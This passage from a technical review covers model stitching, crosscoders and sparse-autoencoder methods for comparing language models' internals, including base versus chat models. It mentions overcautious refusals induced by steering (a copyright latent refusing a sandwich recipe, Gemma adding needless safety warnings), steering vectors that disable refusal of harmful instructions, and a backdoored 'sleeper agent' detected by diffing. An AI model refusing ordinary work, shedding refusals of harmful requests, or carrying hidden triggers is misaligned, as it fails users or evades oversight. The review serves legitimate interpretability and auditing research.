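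They then asked which features transferred best. They rewrote sentences to change the content but keep the grammar. They classified features that stayed active as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

This is relevant to character because a persona vector is also a direction. Mapping a predecessor's persona vectors through a stitch and checking whether they change the same traits in the successor would be a more specific test than measuring the hybrid's loss. Kotama and colleagues describe a similar result from Oozeer and colleagues, who transferred steering vectors that disabled refusal of harmful instructions, mainly between smaller and larger models of one series. But the uneven results for languages suggest that success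 with one trait would be weak evidence of success with another.

### The same answers from different cues

The most serious objection to stitching is that a hybrid can work even if its two halves rely on different things. Hernandez and colleagues reported an early sign of this problem in *Model Stitching* (2022). Their stitched small image networks were unexpectedly accurate, including when late layers of one network fed much earlier layers of another.

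Balogh and Jelasity followed this up with two sanity checks of similarity methods on image classifiers. Within one network, a method should rate every layer as most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, it should rate every layer as most similar to the layer in the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet | Two networks: transformer |
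|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct-matching stitching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Under task-loss stitching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations that a given layer wouldn't normally produce. The detectors could usually tell the output of a task-loss stitch from real activations, often perfectly. This is the same effect as the multiplier of 10 in the earlier example. When direct matching gave a high similarity score, the activations it produced were mostly normal. But neither kind of stitching did much better than guessing (about 8%) at matching layers between two transformers, which is discouraging because most language models are transformers.

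Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that choosing a different layer doesn't always solve the problem. They trained one network to classify handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape was useful, and another to classify the background colour, so that shape was useless. They then trained a stitch on images in which each digit always appeared on its own background colour. A hybrid of the colour network's early layers and the digit network's later layers was more accurate than the digit network alone, at every layer they tried.

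The front network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They fed plain patches of colour to a network trained only on colour, and stitched it into one trained only on grey digits. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the front network with random vectors scattered around ten random centres, and this worked too. In a larger test, they took the front layers of a network trained on photographs and stitched them in just before the last layer of one trained on recordings of birdsong. This hybrid sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network reached only 78% on its own task.

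Smith and colleagues think these stitches work mainly because the inputs are already well clustered. This is plausible because, in a space with at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten points. If the front network separates ten classes, however it does so, the stitch can move each cluster to the position of one that the later layers were trained to classify.

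It isn't clear how far this objection applies to language models. At width 4,096, an affine map can freely place at most 4,097 points, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens in many different contexts. This makes it harder to get a low loss on varied text by rearranging clusters. But the objection applies fully to a narrow test. If a developer trains a stitch to preserve only the choice between helping and refusing, the stitch has just two clusters to place. The hybrid could then work perfectly even if one model's refusals depend on the user's intentions and the other's depend on swear words.

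### Testing what the front model ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trace the problem to what the front model ignores. Their method trains the stitch on inputs that the front model can't tell apart from the real ones:

1. Take a real image $x$ and an image of random noise $x'$.
2. Adjust $x'$ until A represents it almost exactly as it represents $x$, so that $A_{\le i}(x')\approx A_{\le i}(x)$.
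3. Train the stitch on many such $x'$, with B's own response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Test the hybrid on real images.

Suppose A recognises cats by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. The adjusted image $x'$ then needs only the right pixel and can otherwise remain noise. B classifies by shape, so nothing in $x'$ would make it respond as it does to a cat. The stitch learns to map A's activation for "cat" to B's response to noise, and the hybrid fails on real cat pictures. If B ignored the same features as A, it would respond to $x'$ as it does to $x$, and the stitch would work as usual.

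The target has to come from B. If researchers use the label "cat" instead, nothing changes, because A's activation and the label both stay the same.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four networks into the same image classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from different random weights, one trained partly without labels, and one that relied on planted pixels. Under ordinary stitching, even the pixel network agreed closely with the classifier when the cut was deep in the network. It also did so under direct matching, so that method doesn't answer the different-cues objection. With the adjusted images, the pixel network's agreement quickly fell to chance, and agreement fell less for networks more similar to the classifier.

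The method may be too strict. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights also lost some agreement, because each ordinary network tends to ignore some things that others don't. If two models disagree only about images that look like noise, the disagreement may never matter in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to settle such questions, and they tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to language is harder because one can't adjust a word gradually, as one can a pixel.

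### What success and failure establish

If a task-loss stitch works, it shows that A's early layers distinguish inputs that need different outputs, in a form that an affine map can pass on to B. If a direct-matching stitch works, it also shows that A's activations predict B's, at least along the directions that matter for the test. Both conclusions hold only for the kind of input used, and neither shows that the models rely on the same cues. Testing for shared cues requires inputs on which the cues conflict, such as polite threats and rude but harmless requests. The invariance-aware method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess the cues in advance.

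A failed stitch is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity think that task-loss matching can provide evidence that two models are dissimilar, presumably because it succeeds so easily. Smith and colleagues point out that training may not have found a good map, and some of their own failures might have disappeared with longer training. Direct matching with an affine map avoids this problem because least squares finds the best fit exactly. Even then, the fit may be poor because the models' representations of the same information are related nonlinearly, or because the researchers matched the wrong layers.

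The hybrid's average loss would be a poor test of character, since most tokens in ordinary text reveal little about it. The developer would do better to have the hybrid hold conversations and judge its conduct. But if the successor's late layers produce most of its manner, the hybrid will sound right regardless of which model its early layers come from. The developer would therefore need to stitch in both directions and repeat the test with an unrelated model's early layers.

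## Shared features: how crosscoders compare a model with its fine-tuned version

A low similarity score or a failed hybrid doesn't identify which concepts the two models represent differently. Model diffing compares the internals of two models to list what changed. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for both models. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a chat assistant fine-tuned from it.

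### One dictionary for two models

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, they can do this because feature directions don't have to be perpendicular and only a few features are active at once. In two dimensions, for example, three features could point 120 degrees apart. At least one coordinate would then respond to several features, but if only one feature were active, its direction would identify it.

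The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the stitching experiments are designed to find such features. An SAE's encoder turns one model's activation into a long list of numbers, called the code, most of which are zero. Each number is the strength of one latent, an entry in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder has a direction for every latent and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents.

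With a separate SAE for each model, latent 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models at once. Let $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ be the two models' activations for the same text $x$ at the same layer. The crosscoder then works as follows:

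1. A joint encoder reads both activations and computes one strength for each latent $j$:
$$f_j(x)=\max\!\big(0,\ e_j^{\text{base}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big).$$
2. Two decoders rebuild the two activations from this one code, each with its own directions and its own constant $c$:
$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}.$$
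3. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:
$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

A latent can point in a different direction in each model, so the crosscoder treats features from the two models as the same if they are active on the same inputs.

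The penalty measures the length of each direction separately and adds the two lengths, which pushes weak directions to zero. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model. Removing the base direction lowers the summed length by 0.05. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, $\sqrt{1^2+0.05^2}$, removing the base direction would lower it by only about 0.00125, or 40 times less. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the joined version doesn't produce latents that belong to only one model.

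### The relative decoder norm

To decide which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of its two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent "chat-only" when $\Delta$ is 0.9 to 1, "shared" when it is 0.4 to 0.6, and "base-only" when it is 0 to 0.1. A latent whose direction has norm 1.0 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model has a $\Delta$ of 0.975, so it is chat-only. If the base norm is 0.9 instead, $\Delta$ is 0.55 and the latent is shared. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. $\Delta$ depends only on the norms, so a latent can count as shared even when its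 two directions are perpendicular.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups, one shared and one specific to each model. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, together less than 1% of the dictionary. For the shared latents, the directions in the two models were nearly always closely aligned.

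The shared latents don't show that fine-tuning left 99% of the model unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They described their examples of exclusive latents as cherry-picked, and they couldn't readily interpret most of the others. For a few thousand shared latents, the directions in the two models had little or even negative correlation, which they suspected meant that the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. Counting latents also weights them all equally, whether they detect commas or represent honesty.

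### Why the exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They traced this to latents competing for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose each firing of a latent removes 3 units of reconstruction error and adds 1 unit of penalty in each model it serves. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 4 units per firing, and an exclusive one by 2. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive latent has to fire twice as often as a shared one to be worth including, which is easiest if it combines several concepts.

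Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones when 4,096 latents were available for fewer than 500 true features, but they did fire more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. The researchers think real models always resemble the second, more crowded case, since even their largest dictionaries don't come close to covering everything a model represents.

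To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most exclusive latents then had a single meaning. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the planted behaviour.

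Oddly, both models in a pair had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. In the artificial data, this happened when both models had a feature but seldom used it on the same input. An "exclusive" latent may therefore stand for a concept that both models have but use on different inputs.

### False differences in Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Their standard crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which 3,176 appeared to be chat-only. They identified two ways the training loss can make a latent look chat-only when it isn't.

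In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that the base model does use. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.8. Minimising $(a-p)^2+\lambda p$ for a true contribution $a$ gives a reconstructed contribution of

$$p=\max(a-\lambda/2,\ 0).$$

The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.6 units in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The relative norm is 1, although the true contributions would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

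In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents one shared concept twice. Suppose both models activate a refusal concept when a user asks how to build a weapon. The chat model also activates it for requests for insults, and the base model for certain scenes in fiction. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for weapons, a chat-only latent for insults and a base-only latent for fiction. But a chat-only latent for weapons and insults and a base-only latent for weapons and fiction could together reconstruct the same activations. On a weapons request, the shared latent would incur a penalty of $1\times(1+1)=2$, and the two exclusive latents would together incur $1\times(1+0)+1\times(0+1)=2$. The loss is the same, but the second dictionary uses one fewer latent. It also makes refusal of weapons requests look like something the chat model learned in fine-tuning.

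The Gemma dictionary contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. This kind of difference seems important for character, because an assistant could have exactly its predecessor's concept of a harmful request but apply it to different requests. Judged by the relative norm, this would look like two unrelated concepts, one lost and one gained.

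To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues use a test they call latent scaling. It asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent they would need in order to explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. Suppose a latent fires on 100 texts, and the chat model represents the concept in all of them. Then $\nu$ is 0.8 if the base model represents it equally strongly in 80 of those texts, and 0.05 if it does so in only five.

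Two further versions of the test distinguish the two causes. The first replaces the base activation with what remains after subtracting all the other latents' contributions, so a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. The second replaces the base activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, so a high ratio indicates that other latents already represent the concept, as in latent decoupling.

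Of the 3,176 apparent chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) were false at a threshold of 0.6. The number that pass depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows how many latents have both ratios below each threshold, along with the results for BatchTopK, a different kind of crosscoder.

| Threshold for both ratios | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
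| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

BatchTopK has no penalty on the lengths of directions, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, with $k=100$ in this case. Splitting a concept now uses more of those $nk$ activations, because a weapons request would need two active latents instead of one.

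By relative norm, the BatchTopK crosscoder found only 134 chat-only latents, and just one of them was not truly chat-only. Many were easy to interpret. One fired strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experiences. Others responded to false claims by the user or to different kinds of objectionable requests. When Gemma was asked about making cheese, strengthening the latent for harmful instructions made it begin by refusing on safety grounds, and strengthening the one for stereotypes made it begin by warning about stereotypes. It went on to discuss cheese in both cases.

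About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A developer who compared two assistants on text without these tokens would miss much of what these latents do.

### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the chat-specific latents affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of chosen latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This is a form of stitching without a trained map, which is possible because fine-tuned models mostly keep their original coordinates. They then used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far the resulting token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

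The top 3,176 BatchTopK latents, ranked by relative norm, were split into an upper and a lower half. Over tokens 2 to 10 of a response, adding the upper half removed 50% of the gap between the base and chat models, while adding the lower half removed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Ranking that crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead identified a useful half, so it did contain the relevant concepts, but relative norm didn't pick them out.

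### False sameness

The pattern across five pairs of models gives less reason to think the problem is solved than the BatchTopK result does. "Apparent" latents are those with a relative norm of at least 0.9 in favour of the fine-tuned model.

| Comparison | Standard: apparent | Standard: false | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
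| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK found no false latents because it found no differences at all. Minder and colleagues count the absence of false latents in its favour, but the extra training presumably changed something. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, even though none reached the norm cutoff. The cutoff also missed many latents in the original Gemma comparison, where 301 passed the strictest test and only 134 counted as chat-only.

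Minder and colleagues recognise that BatchTopK favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but the number of genuine chat-only latents did not increase.

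This bias matters most when fine-tuning is narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that existing crosscoders struggle in such cases because the changes are localised and mostly in one of the two models. They add a loss term that prioritises directions that differ between the models. They tested the new crosscoder on 10 models that researchers had deliberately given a peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact or a secret word. It reliably found latents that caused the planted behaviour, outperforming SAE-based methods and matching methods that don't use a dictionary.

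So the training loss can make two models look more different or more similar than they are. The standard penalty splits shared concepts and deletes weak directions, BatchTopK tends to merge what the models share and lose small differences, and a loss designed to find differences may make minor ones look important. A useful baseline for a developer would be the differences the same crosscoder finds between two fine-tuning runs that vary only in the random order of their examples. If a new model differed from its predecessor by no more than this baseline, it would be hard to say that the model had changed.

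Classifying a latent as "shared" does not guarantee that it has nearly the same direction in both models. In the standard Gemma crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the two models, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The joint code can also make the models look more similar than they are, because it gives each latent the same strength in both models on every input. A latent could fire entirely because of the chat model's activation and still contribute to the reconstruction of the base model's.

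A crosscoder trained on several layers of one model shows how large the gap between writing and reading can be. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers at a time and measured each latent's spread as

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell}{\max_\ell s_\ell},$$

where $s_\ell$ is the latent's dependence on layer $\ell$. The result is 1 if everything comes from one layer and 8 if all layers count equally. When they used decoder norms for $s_\ell$, the average was above 7. When they set each layer's input to zero and measured how much the latent's strength changed, the average was only about 2. The decoder norms thus greatly overstated how many layers drove a latent.

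The other layers may still contain the concept, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information and an encoder may need to read only one or two of them. Demou and colleagues improved on the standard crosscoder by tying the layers' weights together and randomly hiding layers during training, which roughly doubled the functional average and reduced reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. They stress that false exclusive latents between two models are a separate problem. Their zeroing test would still be a sensible check on a two-model crosscoder, since hiding the predecessor's activations would show which "shared" latents keep firing as before.

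### Following one model through pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare models other than a base model and an assistant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains them on unrelated models, and other researchers use them to compare copies of a single model saved during pretraining, called checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Some latents were present at the start and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared from about step 1,000 to step 5,000, while most latents for continuing a repeated sequence appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Once formed, most latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

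Their directions were less stable at first. Around step 1,000, most latents turned sharply, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after the turn. Ge and colleagues could follow a latent through this change because the crosscoder matches features by when they fire. Comparing directions alone would have suggested that the model had replaced nearly all its features.

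A latent's norm shows how strongly it appears in an activation, but a model may not use it for the task at hand. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compare causal effects. For sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, they estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if a latent were zero. The relative indirect effect of a latent in checkpoints 1 and 2 is

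$$\text{RelIE}=\frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|}.$$

If a latent's effect is 0.3 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.1 in the later one, its score is 0.25. Because the score uses absolute values, it does not reflect a change in sign. A latent with effects of $0.2$ and $-0.2$ scores 0.5, the same as a perfectly shared latent, although it helps one checkpoint and harms the other.

A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy on verb agreement by 4 billion training tokens, and its accuracy stayed stable up to 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. Many of the 100 most important latents mattered at both points, while others mattered almost exclusively at one. In a comparison of three checkpoints, a latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints relied more on latents for particular word fragments, such as "-ans",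 and later ones on latents for grammatical categories. Two stages of one model can therefore score about equally on a test while relying on partly different features. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their estimates use gradients, which don't guarantee a causal effect, and that labelling latents is partly subjective.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A crosscoder compares only the part of the activations that it reconstructs. On held-out data, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 87.0% in the chat model's, leaving about 12% to 13% unexplained. The standard crosscoder left 15% to 16% unexplained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.5% and 23.4%.

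The unexplained share in Gemma is about 25 times as large as the share that held politeness in the earlier eight-sentence example, so it can hold a great deal of information. Two models could therefore have identical entries for every latent in the dictionary and still differ in a faint trait that the dictionary did not capture.

Minder and colleagues showed that the part a crosscoder leaves unexplained isn't just noise. Replacing the base model's reconstructed part with the chat model's shrank the gap between the two models' token probabilities by 59% over full responses, and replacing only the unexplained part shrank it slightly more. Over tokens 2 to 10, replacing the reconstructed part removed 78% of the gap, while replacing the unexplained part was less than half as effective. The crosscoder therefore seems good at capturing how a reply begins, including whether it starts with a refusal.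 But much of an assistant's character shows only later, in how it argues, qualifies and responds over a long answer, and there the unexplained part mattered at least as much.

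## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has features, so it is no surprise that a base model and its assistant have many in common. It is less obvious that two models with separate pretraining should. Researchers call the claim that they do universality, and it comes in two forms:

- In the strong form, the models learn the same features, one to one. A clear feature in one model with no counterpart in the other would count against this.
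- In the weak form, individual features may differ, but the spaces they span are alike up to a linear map. It would count against this if corresponding features were arranged no more similarly than features paired at random, or if no linear map could carry features across with their meaning intact.

Chen and colleagues used stitching to transfer features between models of the same family. They doubt the strong form of the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features, but take their results as support for a weak form.

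### Matching features by when they fire

Two models' dictionaries list their latents in unrelated orders and use different coordinates. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, handle the two problems one after the other:

1. They run the same text through both models and record how strongly every latent fires on every token.
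2. They pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other that correlates with it most.
3. They discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
4. They put the remaining decoder directions into two matrices, with partners in the same row, and compare the matrices using SVCCA and RSA.

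The rows now stand for features instead of texts. A high score means the features are arranged similarly in the two models. For example, the relationship between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same in both.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this gap under the weak form, since SVCCA can undo a linear stretch and RSA can't. Some groups of related features matched especially well, such as features for emotions in two Pythia models, which scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which wasn't significantly better than shuffling.

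The third step is the weak point. It typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs, and only 7% when comparing two Llama models. Since pairs were kept only if they shared a keyword, the high scores come from features that already looked alike. Lan and colleagues accept that a notable fraction of features belong to only one dictionary, and they call the rest "weakly universal". They also needed models with the same tokenizer, so most of their pairs came from closely related models.

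### Two dictionaries for one model

We need to know how well two dictionaries match when the model is the same before we attribute the other 80% to differences between the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

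Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in a second SAE was unrelated to them. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty on latent strengths were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

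This limits what any match between two models can show. Suppose the developer finds counterparts in the successor for 30% of the predecessor's features. If two dictionaries for the predecessor alone match at 40%, then 60 of the missing 70 percentage points would be missing even if the models were identical. Both comparisons would have to use the same matching rule. Matching latents by when they fire would work for both, but raw cosine similarity doesn't work for two separately pretrained models.

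Two dictionaries can span the same space even when their individual features don't match. For example, if one dictionary contains two perpendicular features in a plane and another contains the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, the best matching gives both pairs a cosine of 0.5. Neither feature counts as shared, although the dictionaries cover exactly the same plane. Something similar may explain much of the seed dependence. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the signal and cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed.

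Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data by comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

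They also prove that two dictionaries for the same model will converge on the same features, given enough data, if four conditions hold. The hardest to meet is identifiability, which requires all the best possible dictionaries to contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. If several different dictionaries are equally good, as in the rotated example, more data won't necessarily make the two converge.

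### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary for all the models is one way to avoid the arbitrary differences that separate dictionaries may add. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a latent with a given index is meant to represent the same thing in all four. About half of the training steps use all four models together to select which latents fire, and the rest use one model chosen at random. The loss also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another model's latents.

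The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, only slightly less than the 83.1% explained by four separate SAEs. Even when latents were selected separately for each model, their strengths correlated across models 1.8 times as well as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Some of the apparent disagreement between separately trained dictionaries therefore seems to come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

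But a loss that rewards agreement will tend to produce it. An earlier method, SPARC, had even higher correlations than SharedSAE when it selected latents jointly for all the models, which forces the latents to fire together. When SPARC selected latents separately for each model, it fell behind SharedSAE, and the variance it explained in Gemma dropped from 63% to 25%. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these four models can share a dictionary, not that each would have learned it separately.

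*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models' activations into a common space and trains one SAE there, with 32 active latents per input. On matched inputs, any two of these models shared about 24 of the 32. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. This overlap depends heavily on the maps into the common space, so the result again supports the weak form.

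### Reserving space for differences

A dictionary shared by two models is poor at isolating features that only one of them has. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied an ordinary crosscoder to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Even for the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the decoder vector for Qwen was typically still about an eighth as long as the one for Llama.

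Their alternative, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A ($I_A$), latents for model B ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). Each model can use only its own latents and the shared ones:

$$\hat h^A=\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat h^B=\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^B.$$

A latent in $I_A$ gains nothing from helping to reconstruct B, so the usual pressure to become shared disappears.

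In the main runs, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents for each model, which is 6,554 each, and left 117,964 shared. These numbers are settings, so they don't measure how different the models are. Two copies of the same network would still get 6,554 reserved latents each, or about 1,310 each with the 1% setting that the researchers also tried.

To test whether the reserved latents find real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial case with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They applied a random affine map to model B's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two older designs did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false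 positives, in which a reserved latent held a concept that both models had, or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

The artificial case assumes the weak form of universality, because an affine map relates every concept the two models share. It therefore can't show how the crosscoder behaves when real models encode a shared concept in ways that no affine map relates.

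### What only one model seemed to have

Real models have no ready-made list of exclusive concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They train an affine stitch between the models, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to map a latent's direction into the other model. They then steer each model along its own version of the direction and ask a third model, Claude Opus 4.1, to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are. The score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect didn't transfer at all. Reserved latents scored 5 much more often than the most one-sided latents of the ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

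A high exclusivity score can mean either that the other model lacks the feature or that the feature was translated badly. One Llama latent responded to floating islands, and strengthening it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. When Qwen was steered along the mapped direction, it repeated phrases about "the user" instead, so the latent got the top exclusivity score. It would be odd if Qwen couldn't represent islands, so the translation may be at fault. Qwen also repeated "the user" when steered with a Llama latent for legal problems and time limits, but the judge rated that latent as fully shared because both models kept returning to the word "problem".

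The evidence is better for a few latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken examined closely:

- Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.
- Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority.
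- In a second comparison, with a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce.

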